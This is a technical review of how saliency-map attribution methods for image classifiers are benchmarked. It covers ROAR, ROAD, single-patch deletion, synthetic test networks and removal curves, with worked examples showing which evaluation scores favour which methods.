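Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, which took about 2,700 training runs. The three basic methods (the input gradient, IG and Guided Backpropagation) did no better than a random map and often did worse, as did ordinary SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of SmoothGrad's noisy maps, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Squaring alone moved the three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring ranks pixels by absolute value, so some of these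 methods' poor performance must have come from using signed values.

One objection, which also applies to evaluator models, is that the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were useless or other pixels carry the same information. They expect redundancy to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy of the information is removed, which is one reason to test removing several different fractions of the pixels. But photographs are so redundant that a tenth of the pixels is enough for 63 per cent accuracy. A map could correctly mark everything the original network used and still score badly, because the retrained network learned to use something else.

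### What the shape of the hole reveals

A subtler problem with ROAR is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class, as the parachute-shaped holes in the ViT Shapley experiments illustrated. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this leak with information theory in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

If $\tilde{x}$ is the altered image, $M$ the mask showing which pixels are missing, and $C$ the class, the information about the class that remains in the image is

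$$I(\tilde{x};C) = I(\tilde{x};C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid \tilde{x})$$

The test should measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask. The third cancels the second if no one can tell from the image which pixels are missing. When the replacement is one constant colour, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and the test also measures all the information in the mask.

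This leak can be large. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80 per cent with masks from one variant of IG, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on whole images. Leakage may also help explain why basic methods did worse than random in ROAR, since a random mask contains no information about the class.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are also missing, the tester solves for all the missing pixels at once. This makes the removed areas much harder to detect, which reduces the leak.

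Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, removing the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant first. When a constant colour replaced the removed pixels, the two rankings were unrelated (a correlation of −0.01), but with the new replacement the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also changed the rankings much less, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 between the rankings with and without it. They therefore dropped retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to about 33 seconds. Researchers still use ROAD to evaluate new methods, as in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

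### Blurry maps have an advantage

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed that both ROAR and ROAD favour maps that remove compact regions. They first compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of birds, retraining the network each time. Neither kind uses any information about the network:

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
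|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.756 | 0.659 |
| 30% | 0.727 | 0.438 |
| 50% | 0.710 | 0.282 |
| 90% | 0.620 | 0.053 |

The random rectangle is far better by ROAR's standard. Blurring the maps of various attribution methods, without using the network, improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD. Scores for Grad-CAM's maps, which are already smooth, showed no clear change.

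Song and colleagues argue that blurring cannot add information about the network, so a better score does not prove that a map contains more of it. They are right, but this doesn't show that blurring makes a map less accurate. Averaging a noisy measurement adds no information to it either, yet often brings it closer to the truth. The random rectangle is stronger evidence against ROAR because it contains nothing that could be made more accurate.

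*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had earlier raised the possibility of the same effect. In its ROAR test on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM was among the strong methods, while with DeepSHAP and IG accuracy didn't drop until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. The paper's own method matched Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed. A poor ROAR score is therefore weak evidence about whether Shapley values or gradients are the better basis for a map, since methods of both kinds produce scattered maps.

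### One patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid the leak by choosing what to remove without looking at the map. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) works as follows:

1. Divide every image into 16 patches.
2. Fine-tune the network on ordinary training images, replacing one random patch with zeros in half of them.
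3. For each test image, delete each patch in turn and record how much the logit of the correct class drops.
4. Add up the map's attributions within each patch.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops, and average it over all test images.

Suppose an image has four patches, the drops are 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1, and a map's sums for the same patches are 4, 7, 1 and 0. The map swaps the top two patches, so its rank correlation with the drops is 0.8. A perfect order would give 1, and random orders would average 0.

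The hole's position is random during training, so it carries no information about the class. Whole images are 16 times as common in training as images missing any particular patch, which matches the test, where each whole image is compared with 16 single-patch deletions. One fine-tuned network can be used to score every method, whereas ROAR needs a separate network for each.

Fine-tuning appears to change the network only slightly. ResNet-50's accuracy on whole images rose from 76.12 to 76.92 per cent, and its probabilities for the correct class differed from those of the original by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The ranking of methods was also stable. Its rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.96 when blurred patches replaced zeros and 0.99 when random patches did, and it was 0.93 with 4 patches and 0.90 with 64.

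### The ranking of 23 methods

Hesse and colleagues counted signed and unsigned versions of a map as separate methods. Two of the 23 work only on transformers. These are the other 21, on ResNet-50 except for the first two rows:

| Method | IDSDS (high is good) | After dropping signs |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 0.797 | – |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.314 | – |
| IG, uniform baseline | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | – |
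| XGrad-CAM | 0.236 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.213 | – |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.111 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.192 | – |
| RISE | 0.131 | – |
| Input gradient, absolute values | 0.127 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ with SmoothGrad | 0.102 | – |
| IG with SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.075 | – |
| Input×Gradient | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| RISE, uniform replacement | 0.065 | – |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.073 |
| Input×Gradient with SmoothGrad | −0.005 | 0.065 |

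BagNet-33 and B-cos are networks designed to be easier to explain. BagNet-33 classifies small regions separately and adds up the evidence, so deleting one patch has almost the effect that its map predicts. Among methods for ordinary networks, IG with a uniform baseline (random pixel values) ranked first, ahead of Grad-CAM and its relatives and well ahead of RISE, the only perturbation method in the comparison. IG with a baseline of zeros ranked below Grad-CAM, so it gained no visible advantage from using the same replacement value as the test. The comparison did not include any SHAP methods.

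Dropping the signs of the attributions halved the score of IG with a uniform baseline but helped the weaker methods. Earlier studies had found that absolute values worked better, and Hesse and colleagues examined the removal curve to find out why. When they recomputed the map after each removal, signed IG and Input×Gradient ranked highest. They suggest that an attribution's sign matters more for small changes to the image, while its size matters more for large ones.

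Training on altered images does not settle which method is best, because ROAR and IDSDS give conflicting results for SmoothGrad-Squared. It was among the best methods in ROAR and far outperformed plain IG there, but on IDSDS it scores 0.075 when applied to IG, below plain IG with or without signs. The only finding common to both benchmarks is that ordinary SmoothGrad does not help.

### Comparing networks

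IDSDS depends only on the order of the drops, so rescaling a network's outputs doesn't affect it. Hesse and colleagues therefore used it to compare networks, which infidelity and removal curves cannot do fairly. Most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 and lower on the transformer ViT-B/16. Scores fell as ResNets got deeper and, for most methods, wider. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales the activations between layers, raised every method's score, and removing the biases as well raised almost all of them further. Methods also scored higher when explaining the logit than when explaining the probability. Overall, more accurate networks had lower scores, which Hesse and colleagues present as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

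Their accuracy figures suggest another possible reason. They also recorded accuracy after deleting whichever patch did the most damage:

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Points lost without the worst patch | IDSDS compared with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.6 | 27.1 | Higher |
| VGG-16 | 72.1 | 25.8 | Higher |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.1 | 25.8 | Higher |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9 | 23.0 | – |
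| ResNet-152 | 78.8 | 21.3 | Lower |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5 | 20.8 | Mostly lower |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.7 | 18.2 | Lower |

The networks that lose least from a missing patch have the lowest-scoring maps, except for BagNet-33, which loses only 13.2 points but has the highest score. If deleting any single patch hardly affects a network, the order of the 16 small drops may be largely due to chance and hard to predict even from a good map. Lower scores for accurate networks might therefore reflect robustness to missing patches rather than worse maps.

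### Does deleting one patch miss redundant evidence?

The same weakness affects the ranking of methods. When two patches carry the same evidence, deleting either one changes little, so IDSDS treats both as unimportant. A map that correctly assigns them a large joint effect therefore scores lower.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they test single patches and not combinations. They argue that the only exact explanation of a network is the network itself, which is too complicated to understand, so any map has to simplify and no single level of simplicity is correct. They add that every deletion test makes similar assumptions.

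That is a fair defence of single deletions as one standard, but it gives no reason to prefer this standard for ranking methods that describe joint effects, as IG and Shapley values do. The standard also favours leave-one-out, which Hesse and colleagues did not include. If applied to the fine-tuned network with the same 16 patches and the same replacement, leave-one-out would reproduce the drops exactly and score 1.

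One could extend the test to cover redundant evidence by fine-tuning on images with any number of random patches missing and then deleting several patches at a time. The masks would still carry no information about the class. But the resulting network would be similar to the evaluator models in the SHAP literature, so the test would be less independent of the SHAP-style view.

### Grids with disconnected cells

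Another approach is to build a network in which some pixels cannot affect the score. It grew out of a simpler test that joins four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measures what share of the positive attribution for a class falls in that class's cell. That test assumes the other cells don't affect the class's score, which can be false. If two cells show different breeds of dog, fur in one may raise the score for the breed in the other.

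*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced DiFull, which rules this out. In DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classification step, so the other three cannot affect its score. Any attribution they receive is an error. Two opposite corners show the same class, to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class whether or not the network used it. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the work to more networks.

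Grad-CAM makes this error. Its weight for each feature map applies to the whole grid, so it marks both photographs of the repeated class. The input gradient, IG and Input×Gradient are almost perfect, and occlusion also does well. RISE does badly. Rao and colleagues attribute this to its random masks, which give a disconnected pixel credit whenever it is visible together with the pixels that matter. More masks would not remove all of this credit, because RISE gives a pixel with no influence the network's average score rather than zero.

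DiFull detects only attribution wrongly given to disconnected pixels. The gradient methods pass because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, but a map with random positive numbers in the correct cell would also pass. On the ordinary grid, where all cells are connected, most gradient-based methods spread positive attribution almost evenly over the cells when applied to the pixels. LRP did much better, though its results varied greatly with its settings.

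Rao and colleagues also found that much of Grad-CAM's advantage on the ordinary grid comes from explaining only the last part of the network. When they applied IG and Input×Gradient to the same late layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM. On VGG19, heavily smoothed IG maps of the pixels scored higher than Grad-CAM.

### Removable parts

FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, uses computer-generated birds made of separate parts. The tester deletes one part at a time and compares the change in the network's output with the importance the map assigns to that part. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble the network's training data.

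In their 2024 paper, Hesse and colleagues compared FunnyBirds scores with IDSDS, with the same single-deletion test without fine-tuning, and with a removal curve. High is good in every column:

| Method | IDSDS | Without fine-tuning | Removal curve | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, uniform baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.562 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 | 0.555 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 | 0.587 |
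| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 | 0.576 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 0.545 |

Grad-CAM ranks first when the altered images are unfamiliar to the network, but a version of IG does when they are familiar. Across the 19 methods with published scores on every test, the IDSDS ranking correlates at 0.89 with its version without fine-tuning, 0.67 with FunnyBirds and 0.37 with the removal curve. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for less of the disagreement than deleting many patches instead of one.

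### Networks built by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, go further and write some of the networks themselves. Like unit tests in software, each small network performs one known operation. In one, a feature cancels the effect of another. In a second, a feature determines the weight of another. Lee and colleagues derived the correct attributions by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, and also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks. These are mean squared errors, where low is good:

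| Method | Cancelling, hand-built | Cancelling, trained | Interacting, hand-built | Interacting, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

IG fails on the hand-built cancelling network because the cancellation reduces the hidden-layer gradients to zero, so neither feature gets any attribution. Shapley value sampling detects the conflict by trying many combinations of features. KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values but with more than eight times the error, so its poor result comes from estimation error, not from the definition of Shapley values.

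IG's perfect score on the interacting features needs more careful interpretation. As in the $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example, part of the difference may come from how each method divides credit for a joint effect rather than from an error in representing the network.

The image tests in XAI-Units use trained networks and compare only DeepLIFT, Input×Gradient and IG. The images show shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often on every background, about 95 per cent of the attribution in a convolutional network fell on the object. When certain objects and backgrounds tended to occur together, the share dropped to about half, as expected if the network had learned to use the background. Scores differed less between the three methods than between training runs, so these tests hardly separate the methods.

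The hand-built networks exposed a fault in the Captum library. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a task with irrelevant features, which Lee and colleagues traced to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place. Correcting the step reduced the error to zero.

### Watermarks and an edge filter

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps reflect what a network has learned or only what stands out in the picture. They trained small convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so the watermark was unrelated to the class. The third had no watermarks.

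The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on images where the watermark indicated the class, but 0.79 on images where it did not. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation of the classes, and 0.5 is the score for guessing. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both kinds of image.

The maps barely reflected this difference. For IG, Gradient SHAP (the variant of Expected Gradients), two versions of LRP and the older gradient-based method Deconvolution, the watermarked area received about twice the average attribution whenever a watermark was present, in all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had indicated the class in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. Including the networks trained without watermarks raised the share explained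 by training to between 8 and 31 per cent, mostly because the watermark received the highest attribution in those networks.

An edge filter that ignores the network produced similar maps. (Hooker and colleagues had also included an edge filter in ROAR, and the basic gradient methods did no better than it.) In another experiment with animals and vehicles, brightening the whole picture raised the attribution of its lightness channel for every method except Deconvolution, regardless of what the network had learned about lightness.

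Clark and colleagues conclude that salience drives the maps more than anything the network has learned. But a watermark can affect the output without helping to identify the class. As they acknowledge, a network may detect the mark in order to subtract it from the animal underneath. An unfamiliar mark may also confuse the network. A faithful map should highlight the watermark in either case. The study measured accuracy but not how much the watermark changed the class score in each image, so we can't tell how much of the attribution was wrong. The maps also used absolute values, which hide whether the watermark counted for or against a class.

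The methods' formulas explain part of the result. When Clark and colleagues inverted the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, the watermark's attribution fell instead of rising for Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, and for IG in two of the three kinds of network. IG and Gradient SHAP multiply by the distance from a baseline, which was set to zero in this study, and that version of LRP is close to Input×Gradient. All three therefore tend to give more attribution to pixels with large values. Deconvolution does not multiply by the pixel value, and its attribution for the watermark still rose. A different baseline might reduce the effect, but the study used default settings.

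The comparison between the first two kinds of network is harder to dismiss. One used the watermark to identify the class and the other did not, but a viewer could hardly have told the networks apart by their maps.

### From a known answer to an ordinary classifier

Lee and colleagues warn that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones, and their table supports this. Shapley value sampling clearly beats IG on the hand-built cancelling network but narrowly loses to it on the trained one. On the interacting features, IG scores perfectly with the hand-built network but falls slightly behind with the trained one. They suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish. The trained networks also make mistakes, so the stated answer is no longer exactly right for them. FunnyBirds has a similar limit, since IG does better there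 with a baseline of zeros but does better on photographs with random pixel values.

Some failures on artificial tasks also occur in ordinary classifiers because they come from the method's formula. Grad-CAM applies a single weight to each feature map across the whole image, so it can mark a second dog that played no part in the decision. IG with a black baseline always assigns zero attribution to black pixels. By contrast, the gradient's success on DiFull depends on connections that Rao and colleagues had cut. In an ordinary classifier, nearly every pixel has some effect on the score, so an attribution method has the harder task of estimating how much.

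## Whether a score favours the methods it resembles

Leave-one-out would get a perfect score on IDSDS, the single-deletion test, if it used the same patches and replacement as the test. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that no map can beat leave-one-out on this kind of correlation. They then ask why anyone who accepts the correlation as the measure of a good map would use another method.

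Other scores also favour particular maps, though less obviously. For tests that use squared error, a short derivation shows which map scores best and how much worse every other map scores.

### The best map for a squared error

Infidelity changes the image by a random amount $I$ and compares the predicted change in the score, $\sum_i I_i\phi_i$, with the actual change. Setting the derivative of the mean squared error to zero gives a condition on the best map, $\phi^*$:

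$$\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\,\phi^* = \mathbb{E}\big[I\,\big(f(x) - f(x-I)\big)\big]$$

Yeh and colleagues solve this in general and show that different perturbations lead to different well-known methods. If $I$ is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the matrix on the left is $\sigma^2$ times the identity. A standard property of the normal distribution, Stein's lemma, turns the right-hand side into $\sigma^2$ times an average gradient, so

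$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x - I)\big]$$

This is SmoothGrad's output, the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image. As the noise shrinks, it becomes the plain input gradient.

The error of any other map follows from the same algebra:

$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = \text{infidelity}(\phi^*) + \sigma^2 \sum_i (\phi_i - \phi_i^*)^2$$

With Gaussian noise, infidelity therefore ranks maps by their distance from a SmoothGrad map made with the same noise. Zhou and Shah point out that anyone can design a test that a chosen method will win, by scoring maps on their distance from that method's own map. Infidelity with Gaussian noise is equivalent to such a test, although SmoothGrad doesn't appear in its definition. A smoothed gradient is the best linear description of how the classifier's score responds to this noise, so the test isn't a bad one, but a good result for SmoothGrad on it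 is not independent evidence for the method.

### Why Shapley weights give Shapley values

A different perturbation gives Shapley values. Draw a random set $S$ of visible features, with each set's probability proportional to $(|S|-1)!\,(M-|S|-1)!$, where $M$ is the number of features. These are KernelSHAP's weights in another form. Covert and colleagues use them to train ViT Shapley, which minimises

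$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

while keeping the total of the attributions fixed at the score with all features visible minus the score with none.

To find the minimum, take the condition for feature $i$ and subtract the condition for feature $j$. The terms for all other features cancel by symmetry, which leaves

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{T \not\ni i,j} \frac{|T|!\,(M-|T|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\big(v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\})\big)$$

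Subtracting the Shapley formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ gives the same expression. The best map and the Shapley values can therefore differ only by a constant added to every feature, and that constant is zero because both must sum to the same fixed total.

Here too, how far a map's error is above the minimum depends only on the map's distance from the best one. Covert and colleagues prove that the training loss limits how far the explainer's output can be from the exact Shapley values, so the explainer can learn these values without being trained on any of them. With 196 patches, the squared distance is at most about 11.7 times the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum.

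The earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero, shows how easily the winner changes:

| What the test sets to zero | Best map | Method that gives this map |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ or $x_2$, one at a time | (1, 1) | Leave-one-out |
| $x_1$ alone, or both | (1, 0) | IG |
| $x_1$, $x_2$ or both, equally often | (⅔, ⅔) | None of these three |
| $x_1$ or $x_2$, one at a time, with the total fixed at 1 | (½, ½) | Shapley values |

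*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes eight methods, including KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and IG, as ways of approximating the network near an input with a simpler function. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure the error. The paper proves that no method can be best for every choice of nearby inputs, a result it calls a "no free lunch" theorem. It recommends choosing a method to suit the inputs of interest, and the same reasoning applies to choosing a test.

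The literature a score comes from does not reliably show which methods it favours. Infidelity, for example, comes from the gradient literature, but it favours Shapley values when it uses Shapley weights and the attributions must sum to a fixed total.

### Adding the map to the image

EvalAttAI, which repeatedly adds a fraction of the map to the image, favours the gradient for a similar reason. For a small step $\varepsilon$,

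$$f(x + \varepsilon\phi) = f(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i \phi_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \text{terms of order } \varepsilon^2$$

Among all maps of the same length (the square root of the sum of squared values), the one proportional to the gradient gives the largest sum of products of map and gradient values, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So no other map of that length can change the score faster at first, whatever the network has learned.

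The argument covers only small steps and maps of equal length. As the steps add up, the terms in $\varepsilon^2$ start to matter, and a map that differs from the gradient can score better than the gradient.

### One function, two correct maps

Suppose a network looks for a dog, and a picture contains two dogs and some grass. Seeing either dog is enough, and the grass adds a little to the score:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2) + 0.2\,x_3$$

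Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the dogs and $x_3$ is the grass. Each is 1 in the picture and 0 in the baseline, so the score is 1.2 for the picture and 0 for the baseline.

The gradient at the picture is (0, 0, 0.2), because slightly fading one dog changes nothing while the other is in full view. Leave-one-out gives the same map. Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), since whichever dog appears first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. IG gives the same values as Shapley, because the gradient for each dog is 1 on the first half of the line from the baseline to the picture and 0 on the second half.

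The removal curves below use zero as the replacement. The two dogs tie in both maps, and swapping them doesn't change the areas.

| Test | Order | Score at each step | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Shapley values | dog, dog, grass | 1.2, 1.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.667 |
| Deletion, gradient | grass, dog, dog | 1.2, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.867 |
| Insertion, Shapley values | dog, dog, grass | 0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.867 |
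| Insertion, gradient | grass, dog, dog | 0, 0.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.667 |

Shapley values win both tests, since a low area is good for deletion and a high one for insertion. But the gradient wins the two tests that use small or single changes:

| Test | Shapley values and IG | Gradient and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity with small noise (low is good) | $0.5\sigma^2$ | 0 |
| Correlation with single deletions (high is good) | −1 | +1 |

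IG uses gradients but agrees with Shapley values, while leave-one-out hides parts of the image but agrees with the gradient, so the methods don't divide by family. Both maps are also correct, because removing one dog doesn't change the score, and the dogs together produce most of it.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) explains such differences by separating the effect of each feature alone from the effects of interactions between features. Each dog alone adds 1, but both together also add only 1, so their interaction is −1. The Shapley value assigns half of this interaction to each dog, so each scores 0.5. Leave-one-out assigns all of it to each dog, so each scores 0.

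Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method should count each interaction exactly once, dividing it among the features involved. Shapley values and IG do this, but leave-one-out counts an interaction between two features twice, once for each feature. The principle is reasonable for dividing up the whole score, but it is no reason to reject leave-one-out for measuring what happens when one patch is removed.

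In the same example, when a test moves the image along the map, the step size determines which map lowers the score more. Subtracting a map scaled to a short length $t$ lowers the score by $0.2t$ for the gradient and about $0.054t$ for Shapley values. At a length of 1.47, the score falls by 0.29 for the gradient and 1.08 for Shapley values, because subtracting the Shapley map at that length removes both dogs.

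### When the Shapley order is not the best order

Shapley values scored best on both removal curves, but they don't give the best insertion order. Inserting one dog, then the grass, then the other dog gives scores of 0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2 and an area of 0.933, the highest of any order. This order does best because, once one dog is visible, the grass adds more to the score than the second dog would.

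The same order is the worst for deletion, where its area is also 0.933. It leaves a dog in view until the last step, so the score doesn't fall below 1.0 before then. As with the bicycle, no ranking can be best on both tests.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, work out when this happens. An interaction affects an insertion curve only from the step at which its last member appears. A negative interaction therefore does least damage when one of its members comes late. If $\Delta_u$ is the effect that belongs to the set of features $u$ as a whole, and $\ell(u)$ is the position of its last member in the order, the scores along the curve add up to

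$$\sum_{u} \big(M - \ell(u) + 1\big)\,\Delta_u$$

Moving the second dog from second place to third means that the interaction of −1 counts at one step instead of two, which raises the sum by 1. Putting the grass ahead of that dog lowers it by 0.8, so the sum rises by 0.2 overall and the area by a third of that. The Shapley formula can't reflect this because it splits every interaction equally among its members, regardless of when they appear.

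Hama and colleagues also prove that the Shapley order is best if a model adds up the contributions of its features. The result extends to any increasing function of such a sum, which includes the probability from a logistic regression. If that function is differentiable, IG gives the best order too. On their two tabular datasets, KernelSHAP did best overall, and IG did nearly as well with much less computation.

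Removal curves therefore favour Shapley values when a network is nearly additive, but this link is much weaker than the one between small-noise infidelity and the smoothed gradient. Photographs often contain redundant evidence, like the two dogs, which weakens the link further. Hama and colleagues treat Shapley values and the area under the removal curve as reasonable proxies for each other, and do not regard either as wrong when the two conflict.

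### Five choices behind every map

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace differences between attribution methods to five mathematical choices. They maintain that no method is free of assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Their list describes methods, but tests involve similar choices, which the last column adds:

| Choice | Question it answers | Example in a method | Counterpart in a test |
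|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | The masked-image score $v(S)$ in SHAP | Using the original network or an evaluator model |
| Reference | What is the image compared with? | The baseline in IG | The replacement for removed pixels |
| Path | Which images lie between the two? | The gradual sharpening in Blur IG | The partly restored images on an insertion curve |
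| Perturbation distribution | Which changes count as local? | The random masks in RISE | Noise, squares or random sets in infidelity |
| Conservation rule | What quantity do the values share out? | The score that LRP hands back | The output change that attributions should add up to |

A method that matches a test on one or more rows may have an advantage, even if the two come from different literatures. For example, Blur IG shares its reference, though not its path, with an insertion curve that starts from a blurred image. Leave-one-out can share both its reference and its perturbations with a single-deletion test. A win is more informative when the method's design differs from the test's.

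### Searching for a high score

If a removal curve defines a good ranking, a computer can search for the ranking with the best curve. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) compares several ways of doing this, with each photograph divided into about 64 regions that follow its colours and edges. Greedy search, which comes from earlier work, tries each remaining region, adds the one that most improves its objective, and repeats until every region is ranked. This takes about 4,100 runs of the network per image.

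These are their results for correctly classified ImageNet photographs and CLIP ResNet-101, a network trained to match pictures with captions:

| Method | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| CoPAIR, then greedy search | 0.704 | 0.075 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.685 | 0.072 |
| Greedy search | 0.668 | 0.046 |
| RISE | 0.450 | 0.111 |
| Input gradient | 0.339 | 0.210 |

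Greedy search beats RISE by 0.218 on insertion, and its deletion area is less than half of RISE's. CoPAIR and TRACE, the study's own methods, choose a better starting set for the greedy search. CoPAIR merges the regions into larger groups and tries the most promising groups singly and in pairs. TRACE samples sets of eight regions, keeps the best fifth, and then samples more sets like those.

Both raise the insertion score but worsen the deletion score, as the dog–grass–dog order did. In the main experiments, the starting sets are chosen only by how well their regions restore the class score, without considering the effect on deletion.

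Other results show that different maps can have similarly high scores. In an experiment with 100 photographs and a CLIP vision transformer, greedy search had an insertion area of 0.839. Starting from randomly chosen regions lowered it only to about 0.825, although deletion worsened from 0.108 to between 0.129 and 0.143. When TRACE searched for eight regions, its top four overlapped by only 43 per cent with the four it chose when searching for four. Some of this difference may be chance, because TRACE samples at random and several sets may score almost equally well.

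### Training a network to rank pixels

Searching for a high-scoring order for every image is slow, so some researchers train a second network to predict one. A slight change to a map either leaves the order as it was or swaps two pixels, so the deletion and insertion areas have no useful gradient to train on. *Learn to Rank*, an April 2026 paper, solves this with a soft sort in which each region can belong partly to several positions. Its method, AHA, trains a network to lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area directly. Optional refinement steps can then adjust the network for a particular image.

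These results are for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, averaged over three replacements:

| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.55 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.02 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.17 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.65 |
| IG | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.25 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.01 |

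MDA also optimises the removal curves, but separately for each image. TIS does not optimise them, yet it scores better on insertion than AHA does without refinement. Training on a score evidently doesn't guarantee the best result on it, because the network has to predict a good order from a single pass over the image.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, found the same with Ra-NEM, another trained ranking method. During training, they pick a random number $k$, keep the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and reward the ranking if the class probability stays high. Ra-NEM had the best average over four networks. Its insertion area exceeded its deletion area by 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. But on VGG16 it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE.

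Møller and colleagues also point out that one ranking can be best at every size only if the best set of $n$ pixels always lies inside the best set of $n+1$. They concede that this is probably unrealistic for many networks. Deletion in the dog example violates it, because the grass is the most damaging single removal but isn't part of the most damaging pair, which is the two dogs. They argue that anyone who presents a single map implicitly assumes the condition holds, which is a fair point about maps that people read as rankings. Shapley values don't depend on this assumption, because they divide up a score and aren't meant to identify the best set of each size.

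### Faithful by definition, or fitted to the test?

Zhou and Shah give the best argument for accepting maps found by search. They argue that if a score measures faithfulness, the map with the highest score is the most faithful, and every other method is an indirect attempt to find it. They searched for the best ranking of words in film reviews, using a score that combines the effects of removing and keeping words. The search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME (a method that fits a simple model to altered inputs), 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for a random ranking. The searched maps also did well on average on other scores and on tests with known answers, and Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that the maps exploited the model.

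That is encouraging, but the reviews averaged 19 words. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has about 50,000 pixels, so a search has far more chances to find an odd combination that happens to score well.

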